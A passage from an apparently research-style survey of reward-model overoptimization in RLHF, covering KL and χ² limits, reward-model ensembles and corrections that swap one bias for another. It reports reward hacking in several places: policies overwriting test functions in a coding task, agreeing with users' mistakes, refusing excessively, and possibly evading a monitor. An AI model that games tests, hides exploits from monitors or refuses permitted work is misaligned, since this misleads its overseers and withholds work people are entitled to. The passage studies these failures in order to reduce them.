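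Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, likewise describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To study heavy tails, they had to create them by raising the absolute value of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with these stretched scores and a KL penalty, true reward, as measured by a stronger reward model, rose and then collapsed.

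They also tried Rényi divergences, a family of penalties that punish larger increases in probability more heavily as the order rises. The divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient. With orders 2 to 10, true reward rose and then leveled off. The pattern was similar when a policy searched for meaningless tokens that exploited the reward model.

Raising scores to a power does not change their ranking, so best-of-n would return the same answers before and after. The collapse under KL therefore came from how strongly training responded to extreme scores, and would have required no new ranking errors. The Rényi penalties may have done better partly because they were stronger, since all runs used the same penalty coefficient and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the gain in proxy reward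 under a Rényi constraint, but this limit doesn't guarantee that true reward improves.

### Separate limits for the parts of a reward

Developers sometimes add several scores together, and one may become unreliable before the others. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) gave each score its own limit. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using one score for similarity to a reference reply and another for matching that reply's intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic measures of text quality and variety as the true reward.

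Optimizing either score alone, without a KL penalty, first raised true reward and then lowered it. The score at each peak is called a proxy point. A surface fitted to the data from both sets of runs had its highest point at different scores from the two proxy points. The scores are correlated, so raising one changes how far developers should raise the other.

Their method keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference policy while requiring each score to reach its limit. Training raises the weight on a score when the score is below its limit and lowers the weight when the score is above it. Some versions stop rewarding a score once it reaches the limit, while others hold it there. Another version searches for the limits during a single run by periodically measuring true reward. Moskovitz and colleagues report that the approach improved evaluation performance. Dai and colleagues later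 adapted it to a single learned reward model, using the most conservative of several estimated limits.

Setting a separate limit for each reward model can restrain one score without stopping the whole run. If the similarity score starts to reward copied phrases, training can hold that score steady while the intent score continues to improve. With only one reward model, the limit is a form of early stopping.

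### What a limit can repair

Limits are most useful against rare, extreme errors, such as a worthless response that appears once in 10,000 draws. Keeping such a response rare hardly restricts the policy, which can still improve by choosing among more common answers.

They also help with within-mode exploitation when the proxy is wrong mainly near the top. In the earlier example, where the proxy reversed the order of the better half of the responses, true reward peaks at 0.68 under a χ² penalty with τ ≈ 0.19, compared with 0.63 under a KL penalty. Neither penalty recovers the gain that a correct ranking would allow.

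Wrong mode selection is harder to limit. The table uses the earlier two-mode example, in which the worse mode starts with 10% of the responses and scores 2 higher on average. The first three rows show the best result each kind of limit can achieve before the worse mode takes over.

| Method | Worse mode's share | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, λ = 0.22 | 15% | 0.016 |
| χ² penalty, τ = 1.5 | 22% | 0.07 |
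| Best-of-2 | 18% | 0.10 |
| KL penalty, λ = 2, after equalizing the modes' average scores | 10% | 1.00 |

Choosing a better limit raises the gain about sixfold, but correcting the scores raises it about sixtyfold. The worse mode becomes more common under all three limits, and no other setting would prevent this. If two modes have the same distribution of scores except that one is shifted upward, any rule that gives more weight to higher scores will increase the share of the higher-scoring mode. Developers can keep the increase small only by giving up most of the improvement within each mode.

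Pessimism can change the outcome if it changes the reward model's scores. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to give low scores to the answers a policy selects using that model, while still predicting the annotators' choices well. This could lower the score of an overrated answer that the comparisons provide little evidence about. But if the annotators consistently preferred agreement, the reward model must still score agreement higher to fit their choices.

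## Ensembles of reward models: which errors they remove

Pessimism requires some sign of where the proxy may be wrong. An ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same response, can provide one: when the models disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. Averaging their scores also cancels some of the mistakes that only a few of them make. But if every model makes the same mistake, it causes no disagreement and averaging doesn't remove it.

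### Shared and private error

Suppose each model's score is the true reward plus a shared error, which is the same in every model, and a private error, which is independent of the other models' errors. The average score of m models then has an error variance of

shared variance + private variance / m

If the shared and independent error variances are both 0.5, one model has a total error variance of 1, the average of five has 0.6, and the average of ten has 0.55. Adding more models can't reduce it below 0.5. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) expresses this as an effective number of independent models. In this example, five models are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to slightly less than two.

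Disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores across models, reflects only the private part of the error. It can therefore be high when the average score is accurate and low when the average is badly wrong, as this table for five models shows.

| Shared variance | Private variance | Average disagreement | Error variance of the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
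| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.92 |

Afrin and Shihab prove that an error shared by all the reward models cannot be detected from their scores alone. Suppose five reward models all score answers that agree with the user 2 points above answers that correct the user. The agreeing answers may really be 2 points better, or all five models may overrate them by 2 points. The scores are identical in both cases, so someone has to check the answers against outside evidence.

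If errors are normal with variance v, ignoring those that are equal for all responses to a prompt, the average score of the response chosen by best-of-n overstates its true reward by at most √(2v log n). In the example, going from one model to five lowers v from 1 to 0.6, but raising n from 32 to about 320 brings the bound back to its old value. With unlimited models, this happens at n = 1,024.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They prove that, under what they call mild assumptions, optimizing the average of m reward models approaches the result of optimizing the true reward, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√m. This can hold only if the models' errors average out to zero, which excludes shared error. They attribute proxy errors to annotation noise and randomness in training. Averaging can remove the errors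 from randomness in training, but it fully removes those from annotation noise only if the models learn from different labels.

### Why private error does harm

Independent noise with the same spread on every response only makes optimization less efficient. Error private to one reward model does more damage when it is larger for some kinds of response than for others, because optimization selects the responses whose errors raise their scores the most.

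Suppose unfamiliar answers make up 1% of the reference policy's responses, and their true reward is 2 lower on average than that of familiar answers. The reward models score familiar answers exactly, but their errors on unfamiliar answers are normal with mean 0 and variance 4. Half of this variance comes from errors shared by all the models and half from errors private to each. Under the KL-penalized solution, an error variance of v raises the total probability of unfamiliar answers as much as adding λv/2 to their rewards would. The table shows the result at λ = 2.

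| Reward models averaged | Error variance | Share of unfamiliar answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 36% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.2% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 1.0% |
| Perfect reward model | 0 | 0.02% |

An ensemble of five reward models prevents most of the damage, although 60% of the error variance remains. The error the models share still makes unfamiliar answers about 50 times as common as they would be under a perfect reward model.

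### Three ways to combine the scores

The simplest rule takes the mean of the scores. A more cautious rule takes the minimum, so a response scores well only if every model gives it a high score. The third takes the mean and subtracts w times the variance of the scores, where w sets the penalty for disagreement. The table applies these rules to three invented responses, with w = 0.5.

| Response | Scores from five models | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
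|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound correction | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Strange text | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Agreement with the user's mistake | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The minimum and the variance penalty rank the strange text below the sound correction, while the mean ranks it above. All three rules rank the agreement first.

The minimum and the penalty also require scores that are comparable across reward models. Each model's scores for a prompt can be shifted by any constant, so the minimum may follow whichever model has the lowest constant. Developers can reduce this problem by adding a training term that keeps the two scores in each comparison centered on zero.

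#### One expression for all three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from a single expression. They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution p that the ensemble's scores approximate. An imagined adversary may replace p with a worse distribution Q, but pays τ × KL(Q ‖ p) for doing so. The adversary picks the Q that minimizes the average reward plus this cost. The solution gives each possible reward r a weight proportional to e^(−r/τ), and the minimum is

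effective reward = −τ × log(average of e^(−r/τ))

where the average is over p. When τ is very large, the adversary can hardly change p, and the expression becomes the mean. When τ is close to zero, changing p costs almost nothing, and the expression becomes the minimum. If p is normal, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ, which is the third rule with w = 1/(2τ).

Each rule therefore has its own assumption. The mean treats uncertainty as irrelevant, the minimum assumes that the lowest score could be the right one, and the variance penalty assumes normally distributed scores. The strange text's scores are far from normal, and with them the penalty fails badly at small τ:

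| τ | Effective reward | Mean − variance/(2τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| 1 | −0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −18.00 |

A value of −18 makes no sense when the lowest score is −2. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because other features of the distribution's shape are hard to estimate from a few scores. Even the variance estimate is uncertain by about 71% with five models.

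The paper sets τ equal to the coefficient of the policy's KL penalty, which makes w equal to λ/2 and leaves developers one fewer setting to tune. It describes this choice as a simplification and says the two coefficients can differ. The paper's other derivation, from Bayesian inference, gives the same expression with the signs reversed, so that uncertainty raises the reward. The derivations therefore don't establish whether uncertainty should lower or raise the reward, and the paper has no experiments that compare the two approaches.

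The expression also assumes that the ensemble's spread is a good measure of uncertainty. In the first table, the spread is five times the error variance of the average when all the error is private, but about a ninth of it when 90% of the error is shared. If every model overrates a response by 2, the effective reward is too high by 2 at every τ.

### The result that ensembles nearly eliminate overoptimization

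*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of ensembles as a defense against overoptimization in language models. The team followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In some experiments they also flipped 25% of the gold model's labels, because human annotators often disagree.

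Each ensemble had five reward models, fine-tuned from the same pretrained network on the same comparisons. They differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data.

The main experiments used proxies with 44 million parameters and best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws. All three rules reached a higher final gold reward than the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization in either case, but the mean overoptimized with noisy labels.

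Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to stop it, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. Ensembles of four and five models worked about equally well, and better than ensembles of three.

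Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the reward models disagreed during reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, the variance of the models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the mean score, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was therefore moving toward responses on which the models disagreed, as one would expect if it was exploiting errors specific to individual models.

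Although all five models learned from the same flipped labels, the flips are a mild test of shared error because they are random and don't favor any kind of answer. If the gold model always scores corrections above agreement, 75% of the noisy labels still mark the correction as better. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model also judged the results, so any preferences the reward models inherited from it would not show up as errors.

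### Different pretraining and errors that all models shared

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether an ensemble's members need to differ in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, acting as a helpful assistant, and writing factually consistent news summaries. The first two used human preference labels.

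The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they gave different scores to the responses that optimization selected. In the Reddit task, a reward model with 3 billion parameters gave its own best-of-64 choices an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining seed gave those choices 2.63, and models with different pretraining seeds gave them 2.35. Comparing models that differ only in fine-tuning therefore exposes less than half of the overestimate that comparing differently pretrained models does. An ensemble whose members share a pretraining seed will miss many of the errors that pretraining introduced.

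The best-of-64 results fit this explanation. Judged by a larger T5 reward model, the chosen summaries beat the reference policy's 85.3% of the time with one reward model, 87.3% with the mean score of five models with different fine-tuning seeds, and 90.0% with the mean score of five models with different pretraining seeds. Using the minimum score instead of the mean lowered the last figure to 88.3%.

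The next table gives the larger model's scores after reinforcement learning on the Reddit task, again using the mean. The KL penalty coefficient decreases from left to right, so optimization gets stronger.

| Reward models | Coefficient 0.1 | Coefficient 0.03 | Coefficient 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 220 million parameters | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, 220 million | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
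| Five pretraining seeds, 220 million | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| One, 770 million parameters | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, 770 million | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Five pretraining seeds, 770 million | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |

At the weakest penalty, the policies trained with the smallest reward models all got worse, though the one trained with an ensemble whose members had different pretraining declined less. With 770-million-parameter reward models, only the policy trained with that kind of ensemble was still improving.

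These scores probably understate the problem, because the T5 judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data, evaluated only the policies trained with 3-billion-parameter reward models, and its ratings showed more reward hacking in them than the T5 judge's did.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that the policies had picked up from every member of the ensemble:

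- As an assistant, the policy wrote lists in about half of its answers, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data.
- Its Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post.
- Its news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes factual errors less likely but also makes a summary less useful.

Policies trained on individual reward models in the ensemble changed in the same directions. Although the reward models had different pretraining, they made the same errors, so averaging their scores could not correct those errors.

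### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues differ more in their conclusions about ensembles than in their measurements. In both studies, ensembles beat single reward models, but some overoptimization remained under reinforcement learning when the KL penalty was absent or weak. Coste and colleagues conclude that cautious use of ensembles "practically eliminates" overoptimization, while Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

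The studies differ mainly in what they could detect. When a gold model both labels the data and judges the results, a study can't detect errors that the reward models share with the gold model. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, a judge from outside the training data, and direct counts of lists, length and numbers. They also trained for a fixed number of steps, roughly to convergence, at each penalty. Coste and colleagues recorded rewards during training, when a policy may not yet have found the best way to exploit its reward at its current distance from the initial policy.

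The studies also disagree about the best rule. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean usually did at least as well as the cautious rules, but in the earlier study it was the only rule that overoptimized under best-of-n. The earlier study used much smaller reward models, noisy labels and up to 12,500 draws instead of 64, all of which should make private errors more important. The cautious rules also did slightly better than the mean for the smaller reward models on the Reddit task, which is consistent with this explanation.

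### Tests on newer models

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested an ensemble of models from different families. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluator answers "Yes" when asked whether a solution is correct. When the policy was its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with empty assurances that the answer must be right.

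Adding Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models as evaluators and averaging the four log-probabilities made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. Even with this averaging, one low probability lowers the reward a lot. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 0.1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 18%. According to Rentschler and Roberts, the policy found templates that most of the evaluators scored highly. Rentschler and Roberts did not try using the lowest of the four scores or penalizing variance among them.

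Adding outside information worked better than adding evaluators. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of the evaluation prompts included the true answer, and declined only slightly when 1% did. This fits the proof that a shared error cannot be identified from the scores alone.

Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of combining five judges, again on school mathematics. A small model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 test problems. Averaging all five judges' scores selected a correct solution for 10.0% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than a single judge did on average, and the averaged scores overestimated the chosen solutions less. None of the other rules, including the minimum and an uncertainty penalty, was clearly better than the mean. Perfect selection would have reached 36.7%, so averaging missed most of the problems that had a correct solution to choose. Only about 3% of the small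 model's solutions were correct, so these results may not carry over to stronger models.

In another of their tests, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. This estimate may be too low, because the test used another learned judge's scores as the measure of true quality, and any noise in those scores looks exactly like an error shared by all four. A second measure of quality, such as an exact check of the answer, can remove this distortion if its errors are unrelated to that judge's.

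Ensembles need less compute when their members share most of one network. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three scoring layers on one shared network did about as well in reinforcement learning as three separate reward models. The separate models came from the same pretrained network, so they may not have been much more diverse than the scoring layers. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which members with their own small trainable additions throughout the network resisted reward hacking better than members that differed only in a final linear layer.

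*RewardUQ* found that the starting model often mattered more than the method for estimating uncertainty. Adding small scoring networks or a Bayesian final layer to a frozen model worked much better when that model was already a reward model. But ensemble members that start from the same reward model can all inherit its errors. The comparison involved no optimization, so it could not measure the harm from these shared errors.

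### Which of the three failures an ensemble can fix

Ensembles can reduce within-mode exploitation when the models make different errors. If only one of five models overrates a stock phrase, averaging their scores removes most of the phrase's advantage. Averaging could not remove the advantage of the longer summaries, because every model rewarded them.

How much an ensemble helps with wrong mode selection depends on how much the models differ about the mode. In the earlier two-mode example, the proxy scored the worse mode higher by 2 on average. If five models all have that gap, no combination rule changes it. If their gaps vary around 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and they agree on the better mode's score, taking the minimum lowers the gap to about 0.8 on average. A variance penalty with w = 0.5 lowers it to 1.6, and the mean leaves it at 2. Models trained on the same annotators' choices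 probably vary less than this when the annotators had a consistent preference.

Penalizing disagreement among the reward models can even cause a policy to favor agreeing with a user's mistake over correcting it. Suppose the models correctly score corrections 1 point higher on average, but their scores for a correction have a variance of 3 because they learned different facts, while they all give agreement the same score. Subtracting half the variance from the average score then puts corrections 0.5 points below agreement.

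Disagreement between reward models is most useful against out-of-distribution reward error. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models' rankings of a policy's responses diverged as reinforcement learning proceeded, especially under weak KL penalties. But models can also make the same extrapolation error. In the earlier example where extra detail eventually hurts, five straight lines fitted to large samples of ordinary responses would have almost the same slope, and all would predict that reward keeps rising with more detail. The lists may be a real example, because they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. A single model's novelty detector might flag such outputs even when an ensemble agrees about them.

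The evidence for this mapping is partly indirect. The experiments show that ensembles reduce errors specific to one reward model and that some shared errors survive, but none measures the ensemble's effect separately on correct and incorrect modes of response. The counts of lists and summary length come closest. A direct test would train several reward models on comparisons that favor agreeing with the user, vary the pretraining for some and the annotators for others, and track how often the resulting policies agree with mistaken users. If the error comes from the labels, using different annotators should reduce that rate, while changing only the pretraining should have little effect.

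## Whether a matched fix repairs one failure and leaves the others

If the three candidate failures are separate, a fix aimed at one should repair it and leave the other two roughly as they were. Some remedies clearly affect the others too. For example, penalizing unfamiliar answers, or answers that reward models score differently, can shift a policy from correcting users toward agreeing with them.

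In the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, subtracting the same amount from the score of every answer in a mode multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. Correcting a mode's average score this way should therefore change how often the policy gives that kind of answer, but not which answers of that kind it prefers.

Fixes for errors within a mode are more likely to affect other failures. Suppose corrections and agreements are equally common and have the same distribution of scores, but corrections are 40 tokens longer on average because they explain the mistake. A developer who wants to stop padding subtracts 2 points per 100 tokens, which lowers the average score of corrections by 0.8 points more than that of agreements. If the spread of the new scores is still the same in both modes, agreement rises from 50% to 83% of answers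 at λ = 2. The penalty may well have reduced padding, but it has also caused wrong mode selection.

### Two scoring defects in one small example

Wahi gives an example with five possible outputs, small enough to calculate exactly. Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one.

| Output | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
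| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Average true reward starts at 0.31. Under proxy A, best-of-n raises it to 0.68 at n = 8, then lowers it to 0.10 as the search finds output e more reliably. With the KL-penalized solution, true reward peaks at 0.67 and falls to 0.40 by λ = 20. Wahi's third optimizer, a simplified model of prompt changes, can shift probability only along one fixed direction and by a limited amount. True reward ends at 0.60 under this optimizer because it can't concentrate probability on e.

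Under proxy B, best-of-n and the KL-penalized solution both lower true reward from the start, and the restricted optimizer no longer does better, ending at 0.04. Its limits protected it from a defect in rare outputs, but not from a defect in an output that the reference policy already produces half the time.

Wahi studies the two defects separately. If we combine them in one proxy that scores outputs a to e at 0.90, 0.50, 0.85, 0.92 and 1.00, we can repair one defect and see what happens to the other. The table shows average true reward under best-of-n.

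| Repair | n = 1 | n = 8 | n = 64 | n = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Correct the score of a | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Correct the scores of d and e | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Correct all three | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Without repairs, no value of *n* improves on a single draw. Correcting the common error restores the familiar rise and fall as *n* grows, so limiting *n* becomes useful. Correcting only the rare errors makes the result worse, because best-of-*n* almost always returns output *a*, which is worth even less than *d* or *e*.

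Each fix removed the error it targeted. The two errors have separate causes and fixes, but all outputs share the same total probability, so the benefit of fixing one error depends on which output becomes more likely in place of the bad one.

### Correcting length and getting overconfidence

Lamparth and colleagues found a comparable side effect in real training, where a correction removes one bias and optimization then exploits another. They call this reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a public 8-billion-parameter reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from each reward per 100 tokens of response, with four training runs per setting.

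| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Accuracy on MMLU, where the model only chooses among given answers, did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the penalty was responsible.

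Removing the reward for length can change how confident responses are, even though the reward for confidence stays the same. Suppose length and confidence are normally distributed in the reference policy's responses, and the proxy gives one point for each standard deviation of either. At λ = 1, the ideal solution raises average confidence by 1 + ρ standard deviations, where ρ is the correlation between length and confidence. Without the reward for length, the increase is 1 standard deviation.

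If hedging takes extra words, longer answers are less confident, and ρ might be −0.5. In that case, the reward for length limits the increase in confidence to 0.5, and removing that reward raises the increase to 1. If ρ is +0.5, removing the reward for length lowers the increase from 1.5 to 1. Whether a fix has side effects can therefore depend on the reference policy as well as the reward model.

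Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They classify a correction by whether it raised true reward and whether it changed any other unwanted feature.

| True reward | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No visible effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution |

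They then construct four reference policies for which the same reward model, correction and test data lead to four different outcomes: success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection. No score computed on the fixed test responses can distinguish these outcomes, even if the test includes the true rewards. A second theorem shows that measuring true reward and the other features on the policies' own outputs, before and after the correction, is enough to distinguish them. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but developers can use it to decide what to measure. They can still miss changes in a feature they don't think to track.

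The experiment is limited evidence about separate failures. Lamparth and colleagues chose the penalty's size in advance and did not fit it to the reward model's length bias, so it may have overcorrected. Shorter answers may also be less accurate in themselves. Finally, rewarding padding and rewarding confidence are both mainly within-mode errors, so the result shows that two errors of the same type can interact, which is a weaker finding than showing that one type of failure can turn into another.

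They also found a possible link between length and agreement. Eight models wrote 14,375 responses to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore favor endorsement, as in the Great Wall calculation above. In the training experiment, however, the penalty had no statistically significant effect on how often the model gave in to users.

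#### Corrections that pass the usual check

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections using best-of-n with five reward models. The first adjusts scores for length after the reward model is trained. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it lowered the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled the responses to all prompts.

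Best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt, and the correction did much worse within prompts. After the correction, four of the five reward models favored shorter answers on AlpacaEval, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. On school mathematics, all five favored longer answers, and the accuracy of the answers selected by one of them fell by 3.6 points. The second correction, Fein and colleagues' activation-based method, still improved true reward with four of the five reward models.

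Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward biases, and none reported enough to rule out substitution of one bias for another. Twelve reported only gains in the optimized policy's true reward and did not track other biases that might have changed. Past successes with single corrections are therefore weak evidence that the other errors did not change.

### Repairs that open new loopholes

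*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, improving the reward in three stages. The first reward strongly encouraged refusal. The second also checked for keywords from a reference answer, and the third added a keyword check for visual evidence. A much larger model then judged what share of responses were reward hacking.

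| Reward | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages refusal | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Adds reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Adds keyword check for evidence | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Excessive refusal is a clear case of wrong mode selection, and comparing answers with a reference reduced hacking at every size. The evidence check then raised hacking again, apparently because a response could pass by naming objects without using the image, which is closer to within-mode exploitation. However, the rates combine all types of hacking, so it is unclear whether refusals kept falling while empty mentions of evidence increased.

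On questions about charts, an evidence check lowered the rate from 10.0% to 8.5% when a model, rather than a keyword list, judged the evidence. The researchers conclude that a check helps only if it is reliable. This is plausible, but the task changed along with the check, and the model that judged the evidence during training also served elsewhere as the independent judge.

*Steering RL Training* compares several interventions on a single known loophole. Qwen3-4B earned reward for solving programming problems, but its solution could also overwrite the function that ran the tests. Before training, the model did or attempted this in 0.09% of responses. With 256 responses per training step, that is about one every four or five steps, which was enough for the model to learn the exploit. By the end of training, it used the exploit in about 79% of test responses.

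The researchers used monitors to flag responses that exploited the loophole. They either subtracted a penalty from the reward of flagged responses or screened them out of training. With a perfect monitor, the penalty almost eliminated the behavior. Screening left a rate of 0.9% that was slowly growing, because correct solutions that also overwrote the tests still earned full reward. This related behavior became more common and could bring the exploit back.

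With less accurate monitors, penalties generally prevented exploitation better than screening did but reduced programming ability more. One penalty run failed because exploits still earned more than the average response, and training makes any type of response that does so more common. Suppose the monitor never flags honest work but misses one exploit in ten, and the penalty cancels the reward for those it catches. Exploits then earn a tenth of the full reward on average, which is still more than honest solutions earn if fewer than one in ten is correct.

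Optimization can also exploit a monitor's errors. Monitor accuracy dropped by about 16 percentage points during training in the runs where exploitation took over, but stayed roughly stable in the others. In one run, responses grew unusually long, and the language-model monitor was worse at judging long responses. There were too few runs to establish that the policy was learning to evade the monitor. Still, a fix for one kind of answer may introduce a new proxy error that optimization can exploit.

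A third method added a system prompt during training that invited the model to exploit the loophole, then removed the prompt for testing. This gave only partial protection, and results varied widely between runs.

### Counting outcomes does not identify causes

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) classifies failures by whether the proxy reward and an outside judge's score rise or fall. The study used GPT-2-scale policies and 64 prompts. It compared the responses to each prompt at successive checkpoints and calls each comparison a transition. Two language models rated the responses' helpfulness from 1 to 10.

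The table counts transitions in the most aggressive PPO runs, with 256 in each column. Two of the runs subtracted a penalty for reward uncertainty, which Abahana estimated from four scores, each computed with different parts of the network switched off.

| Class | Proxy reward | Main judge's score | No penalty | Weaker penalty | Stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable alignment | Rises | Rises | 26 | 27 | 19 |
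| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls | 37 | 29 | 28 |
| Optimization collapse | Falls | Falls | 27 | 21 | 28 |
| Proxy under-alignment | Falls | Rises | 30 | 28 | 27 |
| Conservative stagnation | No change | No change | 10 | 27 | 10 |
| Mixed | One score changes, the other doesn't | | 126 | 124 | 144 |

The mixed row contains transitions that fit none of the five classes above it. Abahana also marks a transition of any class as evaluator gaming when the two judges' scores move in opposite directions.

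Reward hacking fell from 14.45% of transitions to 11.33% with the weaker penalty and 10.94% with the stronger one. The uncertainty is large, with 95% intervals running from a reduction of 9.0 percentage points to an increase of 2.7 for the weaker penalty, and from a reduction of 9.4 to an increase of 2.3 for the stronger one, so Abahana treats the result as suggestive. The stronger penalty also left optimization collapse about the same and reduced the number of transitions in which both scores improved.

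The counts provide little evidence that the policy was exploiting its reward model. Without a penalty, both scores changed in 120 transitions. The proxy reward rose in 63 of these and the judge's score fell in 64. If the two directions were unrelated, about 34 transitions would show both, and Abahana counted 37. For the penalized runs, the same calculation gives about 27 and 26, and the actual counts were 29 and 28. Much of what the study labels reward hacking could therefore be random movement in two noisy scores.

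Noise might also partly explain why a model that used only measurements from before each transition predicted reward hacking fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.82. Its strongest predictor was a high judge score, and a low proxy reward also raised the predicted risk. Noise alone produces this pattern, because unusually high scores tend to fall at the next measurement and unusually low ones tend to rise.

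Even with perfect scores, the classes describe outcomes, not causes. Padding a correction, switching to agreement and producing a burst of strange text can each raise the proxy reward and lower the judge's score, so all three count as reward hacking. If the judge also scores agreement higher, the switch counts as stable alignment instead. So the study can't show which of the three candidate failures, if any, the uncertainty penalty reduced.

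Its more useful lesson is that average scores can miss reward hacking. In 3 of 12 settings, they showed none between checkpoints, but comparing responses prompt by prompt did reveal it.

### The case for a single phenomenon

Wang and colleagues offer the broadest argument for treating these failures as one. Their Proxy Compression Hypothesis has three parts:

- Compression: an evaluator reduces many human aims to one score, so very different responses can get the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated one may look identical to it.
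- Amplification: optimization searches for responses that the evaluator overrates, especially when they are easier to produce than good work.
- Co-adaptation: when developers update the evaluator and the policy in response to each other, both can settle into the same blind spots.

Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that models trained on harmless-looking shortcuts can later exploit other evaluators. If models learn a general tendency to exploit evaluators, failures that involve different reward errors could share a cause inside the policy, and fixing one of those errors would not remove the tendency.

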